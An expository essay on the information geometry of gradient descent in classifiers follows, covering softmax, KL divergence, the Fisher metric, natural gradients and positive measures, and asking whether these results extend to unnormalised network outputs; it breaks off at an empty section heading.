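# The information geometry of gradient descent in classifiers, and whether it extends to unnormalised network outputs

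## Classifier outputs, probabilities and steepest descent

Information geometry applies ideas from differential geometry (length, angle, curvature, straight lines) to probability distributions. It treats each distribution as a point and a family of distributions as a curved space, so questions about statistics or machine learning become questions about distance and direction in that space. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in the direction that lowers a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers whose outputs are probabilities, information geometry describes this descent in detail.

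That account assumes outputs that are positive and sum to one. The last layer of a network produces real numbers that may be negative and need not sum to one. A separate formula turns them into probabilities, but some learning methods omit it. Whether the geometric results hold for the raw numbers depends on what the numbers represent and how the loss uses them.

### One image, three classes

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the example of a four-pixel greyscale image that shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Suppose the logits are z = (1.0, 2.2, 0.3). Chicken has the highest logit, but the logits are not probabilities, because 2.2 is greater than 1 and the three sum to 3.5 instead of 1.

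The softmax map converts them:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and their sum is 13.09. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives p = (0.21, 0.69, 0.10). The name "softmax" comes from the speech-recognition researcher John Bridle. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990), he wanted outputs that could be read as class probabilities, and he described the formula as a smooth version of the winner-take-all operation that picks the largest value.

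Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the division cancels that factor, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Here z_2 − z_1 = 1.2, which makes chicken e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. The probability vectors with positive entries form the probability simplex, which for three classes is a triangle. Three logits therefore describe a point in a two-dimensional region, and the extra degree of freedom is the common shift c, which does not change the prediction.

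Next comes the loss. If the image really shows a chicken, the label is the vector y = (0, 1, 0), and the cross-entropy loss is −Σ y_i log p_i. With a label of this "one-hot" form, only the correct class contributes, and the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. Had the image shown a dog, the loss would have been about 2.3. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L(z) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_i y_i z_i

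and the derivative with respect to z_i is exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j) − y_i. The whole gradient is then p − y, prediction minus label, which here equals (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the chicken's logit and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the probability it wrongly received. The three entries sum to zero, because p and y both sum to one. A descent step taken directly on the logits therefore leaves their sum where it was.

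### Cross-entropy and the KL divergence

Labels are not always so clean. The same textbook chapter imagines a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. Averaging the loss over the possible labels leaves the formula intact, with a probability vector q in place of y, since the formula is linear in the label. It then splits in two:

−Σ q_i log p_i = −Σ q_i log q_i + Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i)

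The first term on the right is the entropy of q, which measures how uncertain the true answer is and does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(q||p), the extra loss from predicting p when q is true. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Because the entropy is constant, cross-entropy and the KL divergence have the same gradient at every point, and minimising one minimises the other.

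The identity holds at any scale. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies it to next-word prediction, where the model's cross-entropy minus that of the best possible predictor using the same internal state is exactly a KL divergence. The order of the divergence's two arguments matters. When q is a one-hot label and p is a softmax output, D(q||p) is finite but D(p||q) is infinite, as Beggas (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*.

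Later comparisons will use a small example with target q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a uniform starting prediction, p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The cross-entropy starts at log 3, or 1.099. Of this, 0.802 is the entropy of the target, which training cannot reduce, and 0.297 is KL divergence. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the gradient for such soft targets as p − q, which here is (−0.367, 0.133, 0.233). A descent step of size 1 from logits of zero gives the logits (0.367, −0.133, −0.233) and the probabilities (0.464, 0.281, 0.255), reducing the KL divergence to 0.126.

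A soft target such as q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a practical advantage over a one-hot label because finite logits can minimise the loss. No finite logits give a probability of exactly one, so with a one-hot label the loss only approaches its minimum as the gaps between logits grow without limit. With q as the target, the logits sum to zero throughout the descent, and the only such logits that reproduce q are about (1.07, −0.19, −0.88).

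### Gradient flow

The step of size 1 was an arbitrary choice, and a different size would have landed somewhere else. Theorists often remove the choice by letting the steps shrink while their number grows. The sequence of points then approaches a smooth curve that satisfies

dz/dt = −∇L(z)

where t is a continuous training time. This limit is gradient flow. Along it the loss never rises, because its rate of change is minus the squared length of the gradient. In the running example that squared length is 0.207 at the start, so the KL divergence begins to fall at 0.207 per unit of time and slows as p approaches q.

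In *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence*, Datar and Ay (2025) compare three gradient flows that have the same target, loss and starting distribution, and differ only in how movement on the simplex is described or measured. The three converge at different rates, so the loss function alone does not determine the training path. The path also depends on how movement is described or measured, because this affects which direction is steepest. Datar and Ay also find that finite steps and noise change the comparison, so a ranking of flows may not hold for practical algorithms.

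### How the length of a step decides what is steepest

In *Metrics*, a chapter of University of Toronto course notes, Grosse (2021) uses a change of units to show what is missing. A linear model predicts a sum of money from a duration x_1, in minutes, and a length x_2, as y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b. Suppose that on some training example the loss has slope 2 in both w_1 and w_2, where the slope in w_2 is included to make the effect on direction visible. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent lowers both weights by 0.02.

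Now suppose we record the same durations in seconds. The inputs become 60 times larger, and a weight of w_1/60 gives the same predictions that w_1 gave before. The slope with respect to this new weight is 120, so the same learning rate lowers it by 1.2, which is a change of 72 in the old units. The first weight has moved 3,600 times as far as before, while the second has again moved by 0.02. The step that ran along the diagonal now runs almost exactly along the first weight's axis, although only the unit of measurement has changed.

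Both steps are steepest, but under different measures of length. The steepest step is the one that lowers the loss most among all small steps of a given length, and the same step has a different length in each system of units. With minutes, the squared length of a small step is dw_1² + dw_2². With seconds, it is dw_1²/3600 + dw_2², so a change in w_1 adds very little to the length.

A Riemannian metric generalises this. It assigns to each point w a symmetric matrix G(w), and the squared length of a small step dw from that point is

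dwᵀ G(w) dw

with the requirement that every step other than zero has positive length. Amari, in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996), states the consequence as a lemma: the direction of steepest descent is −G⁻¹∇L. The reason is short. One wants the dw that makes ∇L·dw as negative as possible while dwᵀG dw stays fixed, and at the best dw the vector G dw has to point opposite to ∇L. In the example, the seconds metric has 1/3600 and 1 on the diagonal of G, so G⁻¹ turns the gradient (2, 2) into (7200, 2), the lopsided step found above.

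G can vary from point to point. Grosse also discusses the Rosenbrock function, (a − x_1)² + b(x_2 − x_1²)², an old test problem whose minimum lies in a narrow curved valley. Ordinary gradient descent bounces between the valley's walls. One can instead measure a step by how much it changes the two quantities being squared, a − x_1 and √b(x_2 − x_1²). The squared length of a step is then dx_1² + b(dx_2 − 2x_1 dx_1)², which depends on x_1, and steepest descent under this measure no longer bounces between the walls.

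A classifier has the same ambiguity. Raising the logit of class i by a small amount changes that class's probability, p_i, by p_i(1 − p_i) times that amount. This factor is 0.22 at the uniform prediction and 0.0099 at p_i = 0.99, so equal steps in logits can be very unequal steps in probabilities. Ordinary gradient descent on the logits measures steps in logits, because its implicit metric is the identity matrix in whatever coordinates the programmer used.

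Some ways of measuring a step cannot be expressed by any matrix G. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines steepest descent for any norm, meaning any consistent rule for the size of a vector. In the running example, the starting gradient is (−0.367, 0.133, 0.233). If the size of a step is the sum of its absolute changes, steepest descent changes only the first logit. If the size is the largest absolute change, all three logits move by the same amount, the first up and the others down. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes two optimisers used for large networks in these terms. Without its running averages, Adam is steepest descent under the largest-change rule, applied to all weights at once. Muon measures the change to a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which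 the change can stretch a vector.

### How probability acquired a preferred metric

Each metric gives its own steepest descent, so we need a reason to prefer one. Statisticians took several decades to find such a reason for probability distributions. Harold Hotelling wrote about spaces of statistical parameters in 1930. In a 1945 paper, Calyampudi Radhakrishna Rao proposed measuring the distance between neighbouring distributions by the Fisher information, a standard measure of how easily the two can be told apart from data. *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (Nielsen, 2013) dates the geometric approach to statistics from that paper. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (Nielsen, 2018) observes that the early work gave no argument that this was the right metric. Nikolai Čencov (also spelled Chentsov) supplied the argument in a 1972 Russian monograph, showing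 that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only one that satisfies a natural requirement of statistical invariance. In 1986, L. Lorne Campbell extended the characterisation to positive measures, which are vectors of positive numbers with any total.

The connection to neural networks is mostly the work of Shun-ichi Amari, who had studied stochastic gradient learning as early as 1967 and coined the name "information geometry" in 1985. His *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998) argued that when a parameter space has an underlying structure, the natural gradient, which uses the Fisher metric, points in the steepest direction and the ordinary gradient does not. These arguments begin with probability distributions, which logits and several other things that networks produce are not.

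### Four meanings of "unnormalised output"

The phrase "unnormalised output" covers at least four cases, and an answer that is right for one can be wrong for another.

The most common unnormalised output is a vector of logits, which softmax later normalises. Logits are a redundant way to write a probability vector, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) shows that a path of steepest descent on the simplex under the Fisher metric determines the path of the logits except for this common shift, which can vary freely over time. Any theorem about the probabilities therefore has a counterpart for the logits, but it leaves the shift undetermined.

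If the classifier outputs the positive scores exp(z) without dividing by their sum, its output for the chicken image is (2.72, 9.03, 1.35), with a total of 13.09. Beggas notes that, under normalisation, multiplying such a vector by a constant is the same redundancy as shifting all the logits. Without normalisation, adding log 2 to every logit doubles every score, and this changes a loss that compares the scores themselves with a target. The total, or mass, is therefore part of the prediction, along with the proportions between the classes. In the running example, logits of zero give the scores (1, 1, 1) with mass 3, while logits of −1.10 give the same uniform proportions with mass 1, so "starting from uniform" does not fully specify a start unless the mass is also stated. The mass can also change during descent. The step described earlier raises it from 3 to 3.11, although the logits still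 sum to zero.

A network can also be trained by applying a different convex loss directly to its real-valued outputs, without converting them to probabilities. Squared error is the familiar example, and Bridle described it as the common procedure when he proposed softmax. For the loss ½Σ(z_i − y_i)², the gradient is z − y, which is prediction minus target, as with cross-entropy. On the chicken image, this gradient is (1.0, 1.2, 0.3), so descent lowers all three outputs. The chicken output falls because it is 2.2, already above its target of 1, whereas cross-entropy would have raised it. Negative outputs are allowed, and adding the same constant to every output changes the loss. The outputs that minimise the expected squared error against one-hot labels are still the true class probabilities, but the network has to learn to make them positive and sum to one, since no formula enforces it.

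Finally, some models define a probability distribution whose normalising sum is too large to compute. Such a model gives each possible outcome x a score (a negative energy, in physics terms), and the probability of x is exp(score) divided by the partition function Z, the sum of exp(score) over all outcomes. Z has three terms for a model with three classes, but 2^784 terms, a number with 237 digits, for a model of 28 by 28 black-and-white images. The distribution and its geometry still exist, but the training program cannot evaluate either directly. It also cannot compute the exact gradient, because the derivative of log Z is an average over the model's own distribution. Training methods therefore have to work around Z, and they may or may not follow the paths that the exact gradient would have taken.

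### Four views of what carries over

Researchers can give four answers to whether the geometry extends to unnormalised outputs. The first is that learning takes place on the probability simplex and logits are only coordinates for it, so the classical results apply wherever a softmax follows, and there is no special reason to apply them elsewhere. The second is that the geometry belongs to all positive measures, and the simplex is the subset whose total mass is one. On the third view, the geometry comes from the loss function, because every smooth convex loss defines a metric through its second derivative. Cross-entropy is then just one such loss, and normalisation is not essential. The fourth view is closer to an objection. Gradient descent changes a network's weights, and the outputs change only as a result, so a geometry of outputs, normalised or not, describes training only once we know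 how changes in the weights affect the outputs.

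## The view that learning moves on the probability simplex

In Shun-ichi Amari's view, a classifier's weights matter only through the probabilities it assigns. Two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities are therefore the same solution, and a large change in the weights that barely alters the probabilities is a small step. Since the length of a step should measure how far the predicted distribution moves, Amari wanted the natural gradient to replace the conventional one.

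*Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* proves that learning from one example at a time with the natural gradient is, in the long run, as accurate as the best method that processes all the examples together. The paper also suggests that the plateaus on which ordinary gradient descent stalls might disappear or become less serious with the natural gradient.

Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) object in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* that ordinary gradient descent depends on how a program represents a distribution, much as it depended on the choice of minutes or seconds in the earlier example. Ordinary descent takes one path if the program stores the spread of a bell curve as a covariance matrix and a different path if it stores the inverse of that matrix, although this choice should not matter.

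### The Fisher metric as the small-scale KL divergence

The KL divergence already measures how far apart two distributions are, so we can try using it as the length of a small step. Let p move to p + dp. The changes dp_i sum to zero, because both vectors sum to one. Then

D(p + dp || p) = Σ (p_i + dp_i) log(1 + dp_i/p_i)

For small x, log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. Substituting this and keeping terms up to second order gives

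Σ dp_i + Σ (dp_i)²/p_i − ½ Σ (dp_i)²/p_i

The first sum is zero, which leaves ½ Σ (dp_i)²/p_i, half the squared length of the step in the Fisher metric. Exchanging the two arguments of the divergence gives the same second-order term, so the KL divergence is symmetric for very small steps, though not for larger ones. The derivation uses normalisation only to remove the first-order term Σ dp_i.

Dividing by p_i gives more weight to changes in the probabilities of rare classes. With two classes at (0.5, 0.5), moving 0.001 of probability between them has a squared length of 0.000004. At (0.99, 0.01), the squared length of the same move is 0.000101, about 25 times as large. This fits the statistical meaning of Fisher information, since a rise from 1% to 1.1% is much easier to detect from data than a rise from 50% to 50.1%.

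*Information Geometry of the Probability Simplex* (Pistone, 2019) describes a picture of this metric that goes back to Rao. It maps each probability p_i to a_i = 2√p_i. The squares of the a_i sum to 4, so the simplex becomes part of a sphere of radius 2 (for three classes, an eighth of it). A small change satisfies da_i = dp_i/√p_i, so ordinary length on the sphere equals Fisher length on the simplex. The simplex, usually drawn as a flat triangle, therefore has the sphere's curvature under this metric.

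### The natural gradient and why coordinates drop out

The natural gradient is the gradient under the Fisher metric. As Ollivier and colleagues put it, among all small steps at a given KL divergence from the current distribution, the natural gradient picks the one that changes the objective most. On the simplex it has a simple formula. Write f_i for the derivative of the loss L with respect to p_i. We need a vector v, with entries that sum to zero, such that

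Σ v_i s_i/p_i = Σ f_i s_i

for every step s whose entries sum to zero. The left side is the inner product that belongs to the Fisher metric, and the right side is the change in the loss along s. The solution is

v_i = p_i (f_i − Σ_j p_j f_j)

Substituting v into the left side confirms this, because the average Σ_j p_j f_j multiplies Σ s_i, which is zero.

Now suppose that one programmer describes the distributions with coordinates w and another with coordinates u. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to u, and assume that it has an inverse. A small step satisfies dw = J du. The chain rule turns the first programmer's gradient ∇L into Jᵀ∇L. It also turns the metric's matrix G into JᵀGJ, since both programmers must assign the same length to the same step. The second programmer's descent step is then proportional to

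du = −(JᵀGJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ∇L = −J⁻¹G⁻¹∇L

and multiplying by J gives dw = −G⁻¹∇L, which is exactly the first programmer's step. Ordinary gradient descent in u would have given dw = −JJᵀ∇L, which changes with J.

The proof does not depend on G being the Fisher metric. Any metric on the distributions themselves would make the flow independent of coordinates, so this invariance is a reason to use such a metric but not to prefer Fisher's. The reason to prefer Fisher's has to come from Čencov's uniqueness theorem. The result is also exact only for infinitely small steps. Ollivier and colleagues show that, for steps of size δ, two natural-gradient programs in different coordinates differ by order δ² at each step, while a natural-gradient program and an ordinary one generally differ by order δ.

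*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tests the same idea numerically. It expresses a model's internal states in new coordinates, some of which stretch one direction 10,000 times as much as another, without changing the model's predictions. The geometry of the output distributions stays the same to machine precision, as the algebra guarantees, while measures computed from the internal states degrade. The degradation is the more informative result because it shows how much ordinary distances between internal states can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

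### Probabilities and log-odds

The natural gradient flow is the same in all coordinates, so we can choose the ones that make it easiest to solve. According to Pistone, Amari's main contribution was to show that the Fisher metric is one of several useful structures on the simplex. The others come from two coordinate systems, each of which defines straight lines differently.

For n classes, the mixture coordinates are the probabilities of the first n − 1 classes, η_i = p_i. The exponential coordinates are the log-odds relative to the last class, θ_i = log(p_i/p_n). The target of the running example, q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), has η = (0.7, 0.2) and θ = (log 7, log 2), or about (1.95, 0.69).

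Datar and Ay set out how two convex functions connect these coordinates:

φ(η) = Σ p_i log p_i  and  ψ(θ) = log(1 + Σ exp(θ_i))

The function φ is the negative entropy, with the last probability written as one minus the sum of the others. The function ψ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator when the last logit is zero, usually called log-sum-exp. Raising p_i lowers p_n by the same amount, so the derivative of φ with respect to η_i is log p_i − log p_n, and the gradient of φ is therefore θ. The derivative of ψ with respect to θ_i is exp(θ_i)/(1 + Σ exp(θ_j)), so the gradient of ψ is η. The matrices of second derivatives of φ and ψ are the Fisher metric in the η and θ coordinates respectively, and each is the inverse of the other.

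These functions also give the KL divergence, as the gap between a convex function and its tangent plane, which is called a Bregman divergence. At the uniform distribution, where θ = (0, 0), ψ has the value log 3, or 1.099. The plane tangent to ψ at the target q has the height log 10 − 0.7 × log 7 − 0.2 × log 2, or 0.802, at the same point. The gap is 0.297, which is the KL divergence found earlier for this example. The value 1.099 is the starting cross-entropy, and 0.802 is the entropy of the target.

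### Two straight training paths

For the usual loss, D(q||p), the derivative f_i is −q_i/p_i, and its average under p is −Σ q_j = −1. The natural gradient is therefore p_i(−q_i/p_i + 1) = p_i − q_i, and the flow is

dp/dt = q − p

with the solution p(t) = e^(−t) p(0) + (1 − e^(−t)) q. The prediction moves along the straight line from its starting point to the target. The same equation describes ordinary gradient descent on half the squared distance between p and q, so in probability coordinates the natural gradient has turned the KL divergence into the simplest possible loss.

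With the arguments exchanged, the loss is D(p||q), which is common in variational inference, the approximation of a complicated distribution by a simpler one. Here f_i = log(p_i/q_i) + 1, and the flow is

d(log p_i)/dt = −log(p_i/q_i) + D(p||q)

The last term is the same for every class, so subtracting the equation for class n from the equation for class i removes it. This leaves dθ_i/dt = θ_i(q) − θ_i, whose solution follows a straight line in log-odds. *Affine Calculus for Constrained Minima of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Pistone, 2025) gives both solutions explicitly. In probabilities, the second is p_i(t) = p_i(0)^(e^(−t)) · q_i^(1 − e^(−t)) / Z(t), where Z(t) is the sum of the numerator over all classes.

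The paths can differ considerably. Suppose a classifier starts confident and wrong, at (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), with the same target q. Halfway along the line in probabilities, it predicts (0.355, 0.105, 0.540). Halfway along the line in log-odds, it predicts (0.190, 0.101, 0.709), so the probability of the first class has risen about half as much.

*On the Natural Gradient of the Evidence Lower Bound* (Ay, van Oostrum and Datar, 2025) describes such learning as converging, loosely speaking, in the most direct way. This is true in the coordinates that suit each loss, but the shortest path under the Fisher metric is an arc of a great circle on Rao's sphere, which in general coincides with neither line. Datar and Ay also prove that a straight path is not necessarily the fastest. Both solutions assume that the prediction can move freely over the whole simplex. A model with limited capacity can reach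 only some distributions, and Ay and colleagues warn that this restriction preserves the simple geometry only in exceptional cases.

Ordinary gradient descent on logits moves each logit by q_i − p_i. The natural gradient moves it by (q_i − p_i)/p_i, apart from a shift common to all logits, so each error is divided by the class's current probability. At the confident wrong start, the ordinary direction is (0.69, 0.19, −0.88) and the natural one is about (69, 19, −0.9). Ordinary descent initially raises the first class's probability 1.5 times as fast as the second's, although the first has 3.6 times as far to go.

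The same numbers show why invariance fails for finite steps. A step of size 1 in probabilities lands exactly on q, but a natural-gradient step of size 1 in logits adds 69 to the first logit and puts almost all the probability on the first class. Even from the uniform prediction, the logit step lands on (0.720, 0.161, 0.119) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

### The replicator equation

For a general objective that we want to increase, with derivatives F_i, the natural gradient flow on the simplex is

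dp_i/dt = p_i (F_i − Σ_j p_j F_j)

Biologists call this the replicator equation, where p_i is the share of type i in a population and F_i is its fitness, or growth rate. A type gains share when its fitness is above the population average, and subtracting that average keeps the shares summing to one.

*On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) solves the equation for fixed fitness values. Each share is proportional to p_i(0) exp(tF_i), and mean fitness rises over time. From a uniform start, the solution is softmax applied to tF, so softmax follows a path of steepest ascent as t increases. Softmax of tF is also the distribution that maximises the sum of the entropy and t times the mean fitness. Ollivier and colleagues prove a version of this for other objectives, showing that early in a flow from the uniform distribution, the natural gradient improves the objective with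 the least possible loss of entropy.

Subtracting the average also makes the natural gradient on the simplex independent of how the objective behaves at vectors that do not sum to one. Partial derivatives such as F_i require a formula for the objective at those vectors, and many formulas agree on the simplex but differ elsewhere. For example, adding λ(Σ p_i − 1), which is zero on the simplex, raises every F_i by λ. It also raises their average by λ, so the flow does not change.

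*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) points out that the discrete-generation replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule. A type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the average likelihood. The continuous equation follows if evidence arrives in small amounts, so that each hypothesis has the likelihood exp(δF_i) over a short time δ. Bayes' rule then changes p_i by approximately δ p_i(F_i − Σ_j p_j F_j). *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) extends the comparison to distributions on continuous spaces.

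The Bayesian reading is exact for the loss D(p||q). If p(0) is a prior and q is the posterior under some likelihood, then the flow's position at time t is the prior multiplied by the likelihood raised to the power 1 − e^(−t), after normalisation. This is Bayes' rule with the evidence taken into account gradually. For cross-entropy, the Bayesian reading is closer to an analogy, because the fitness of class i is q_i/p_i, which falls as p_i rises, whereas the likelihood of fixed evidence does not depend on the hypothesis's current probability.

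### Logits as redundant coordinates

Everything so far concerns probabilities, and a network produces logits. On the simplex view, this is only another change of coordinates, with one coordinate too many. A small change dz in the logits changes the softmax probabilities by

dp_i = p_i (dz_i − Σ_j p_j dz_j)

Putting this into the Fisher metric gives the squared length of a step in logits:

Σ p_i (dz_i − Σ_j p_j dz_j)² = dzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) dz

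The left side is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. For the image of the chicken, with probabilities of about (0.21, 0.69, 0.10), the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has the rows (0.165, −0.143, −0.021), (−0.143, 0.214, −0.071) and (−0.021, −0.071, 0.092). This matrix is the derivative of the softmax map, and *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* shows that it is also the second derivative of the KL loss with respect to the logits.

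A variance with positive weights is zero only when all the values are equal, so the Fisher length of a logit step is zero exactly when the step adds the same constant to every logit. (In the matrix above, each row sums to zero apart from rounding.) The matrix is therefore not a Riemannian metric on the logits. It also has no inverse, so the formula −G⁻¹∇L does not apply as it stands.

The repair is easy. To follow the natural gradient flow of D(q||p), the logit change has to satisfy

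(diag(p) − ppᵀ) dz = q − p

and the solutions are dz_i = q_i/p_i + c, for any constant c. From the uniform prediction with the usual target, they are (2.1, 0.6, 0.3) plus a common shift. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for a missing inverse, picks the solution with the smallest ordinary length, (1.1, −0.4, −0.7). Its entries sum to zero, so centring, which subtracts the mean from the logits, gives the same answer. Holding the last logit at zero instead gives (1.8, 0.3, 0), the change in the log-odds. All these choices move the probabilities by q − p.

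*On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning* (2020) treats the pseudo-inverse as one of several possible choices, and *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) examines whether the natural gradient stays invariant in models with surplus parameters when it is computed with the pseudo-inverse. For logits alone, the calculation above shows that the choice affects only the common shift. Beggas states the underlying fact that softmax is one-to-one and has a smooth inverse on the logits that sum to zero.

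### Recent uses of these coordinates

Converting between probabilities and logits can simplify a problem considerably. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* applies this conversion to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the network design behind large language models) combines information from different positions in a text. At each position, attention applies softmax to a set of scores s to obtain weights that sum to one. In the paper's model, the weights move towards their softmax values by a Fisher gradient flow instead of jumping to them. The loss is a constant plus τ times the KL divergence from the weights to the softmax of s/τ, where the temperature τ controls how strongly softmax favours the highest scores.

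This is the flow of D(p||q) again. On the simplex it is a nonlinear equation, but in logits u it becomes

du/dt = γ(s − τu)

where γ sets the speed. The solution is an exponentially weighted average of past scores, with a memory of about 1/(γτ). If the log-odds of the softmax target drift at a rate of at most L, the lag eventually falls to L/(γτ) or less. Standard transformers compute the softmax directly, so these equations describe a proposed mechanism, not the one in use.

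Manenti and Alippi (2026), in *Beyond Softmax*, argue that logits make ordinary gradient descent less direct. Every logit interacts with every other, because the Fisher matrix entry for two different classes i and j is −p_i p_j. Their replacement, catnat, reaches a class through a tree of two-way decisions. For the animal image, one score could decide between chicken and not-chicken, and another between cat and dog. A function a(s) turns each score into the probability of taking one branch, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path.

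The Fisher matrix of these scores is diagonal. The entry for a decision is the probability of reaching it, times a′(s)²/(a(1 − a)), where a′ is the derivative of a. Manenti and Alippi also propose a sine-shaped function for a, which makes the second factor constant, at 1/4 with their settings. For the chicken image, the first decision then has an entry of 0.25, and the choice between cat and dog, which is reached with probability 0.31, has an entry of 0.08.

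The simplex under the Fisher metric is part of a sphere in any coordinates, so the result cannot literally be a flatter statistical manifold, as they describe it. For three classes, the sine-shaped scores are, after rescaling, latitude and longitude on that sphere. The matrix is diagonal because the grid lines cross at right angles, but the surface is as curved as before.

Manenti and Alippi tested catnat on choices that a network makes internally, with no label for the right one. In one test, networks had to recover the probabilities of links in a graph. When the true probability was 0.9, the mean error was 0.0108 with softmax and 0.0023 with sine-shaped catnat. However, each link is either present or absent, so the Fisher matrix for that single decision has one entry and is always diagonal. The gain in this test therefore has to come mostly from the sine function, and catnat with the usual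 sigmoid function predicted no better than softmax.

The tests on images of handwritten digits are better evidence for the tree. In a generative model with 10 internal variables of 32 options each, the negative log-likelihood on unseen images (lower is better) was 98.6 with softmax, 96.6 with sigmoid catnat and 96.9 with sine catnat. With 20 variables of 8 options, the three were within 0.3 of one another. On Atari games, sine catnat scored 406 in Breakout, against 398 for softmax, and 2,164 in Seaquest, against 1,875, but the runs overlapped widely in both games.

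Catnat can help practical optimisers such as Adam because the path they follow depends on the choice of coordinates. An exact natural gradient flow would gain nothing from it, since it follows the same path in any coordinates. Catnat makes the Fisher matrix diagonal for the scores, but Manenti and Alippi note that the matrix for the network's weights is generally not diagonal. None of these tests involved the labelled outputs of an ordinary classifier.

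### Outputs that no softmax follows

The simplex view gives a complete answer only for logits that a softmax turns into probabilities. The argument that logits are redundant requires a loss whose value stays the same when the same constant is added to every logit, and many losses do not have this property.

For example, squared error on the chicken image has gradient (1.0, 1.2, 0.3). Lowering all three outputs by a small amount ε reduces the loss by about 2.5ε, but the Fisher length of this step is zero. The steepest direction is the one that reduces the loss most per unit of length, and here that ratio has no upper limit, so no steepest direction exists. The pseudo-inverse still gives a step, but only by discarding the common shift. Its steps sum to zero, so the outputs would always total 3.5, while the target totals 1. The same problem arises for positive scores whenever the loss depends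 on their total.

The entries of a model's Fisher matrix are averages over the model's own distribution. When the partition function is too large to compute, a program can only estimate these averages from samples. Ollivier and colleagues note that each sample contributes a matrix of rank one, so the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer distinct samples than parameters.

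## The view that the geometry belongs to all positive measures

The Fisher metric on the simplex assigns no length to a change in the total of a classifier's scores, because every point of the simplex has the same total. One remedy is to start with the larger space of all positive measures m on the set of classes, which can have any total. This space is called the positive cone because it consists of rays from the origin, since multiplying a positive measure by a positive number gives another positive measure. On this view, the simplex is one slice of the cone, and normalisation is an optional constraint.

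Campbell (1986), in *An extended Čencov characterization of the information metric*, found it more convenient for some purposes to treat the simplex as a surface inside the cone. Lebanon (2012), in *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry*, did the same for models that, like classifiers, predict one thing from another. Such a model is a table with one row per input and one column per class, and normalisation requires each row to sum to one. A thousand images therefore give a thousand equations. Lebanon first proved the main theorem without these equations, partly because the notation was simpler, and then added them to obtain the normalised case.

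The cone is also useful in practice because many quantities do not naturally sum to one. Amari (2009), in *α-Divergence Is Unique, Belonging to Both f-Divergence and Bregman Divergence Classes*, gives the example of a visual signal, which is an array of non-negative numbers. In *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry*, Oda (2026) describes experiments that fire particles at a target and record where they go. The total shows how strongly the target scatters, and dividing by it would discard that information.

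### The cone metric

The metric on the cone has the same formula as the Fisher metric,

Σ (dm_i)²/m_i

but the changes dm_i no longer have to sum to zero. It also has a similar statistical meaning. Suppose that a detector counts the events in each class, and that each count follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for the number of random events in a fixed time) with mean m_i. The log-likelihood of a count k is k log m_i − m_i plus a constant. Its derivative is k/m_i − 1, and the variance of this derivative, which is the Fisher information, is 1/m_i. Adding up independent classes gives the cone metric. Oda states the same result for continuous outcomes. A step in the cone is therefore long when counts would easily reveal it. Campbell's theorem permits other metrics on the cone as well, so this one is the simplest choice but not the only one.

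The map a_i = 2√m_i, which turned the simplex into part of a sphere, turns the cone into the part of ordinary flat space where every coordinate is positive. This is because the a_i can be any positive numbers and da_i = dm_i/√m_i, so the squared length Σ (dm_i)²/m_i equals Σ (da_i)², the ordinary squared length. The measures with total M satisfy Σ a_i² = 4M, so they lie on a sphere of radius 2√M. For M = 1 these measures form the simplex, whose curvature *Spectral duality structures and the Fisher–Rao geometry of reset distributions* (2026) gives as 1/4. The simplex is therefore curved, like the surface of a ball, even though the space around it is flat.

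Distances are easy to compute because the shortest path between two positive measures is a straight line in the a_i. A path that has to stay on the simplex must follow the sphere. Between the confident wrong prediction from the previous section, (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), and the target, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the straight line has length 2.11 and the arc has length 2.23. The total falls to 0.72 halfway along the straight line, because the line passes inside the sphere.

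Mielke (2025), in *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances*, traces a confusion over names to this difference. Shizuo Kakutani named the straight-line distance after Ernst Hellinger in 1948. "Fisher–Rao distance" should mean the length of the shortest path within the chosen set of measures. If that set is the whole cone, the two distances are equal, so some writers use the names interchangeably.

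### Mass and shape

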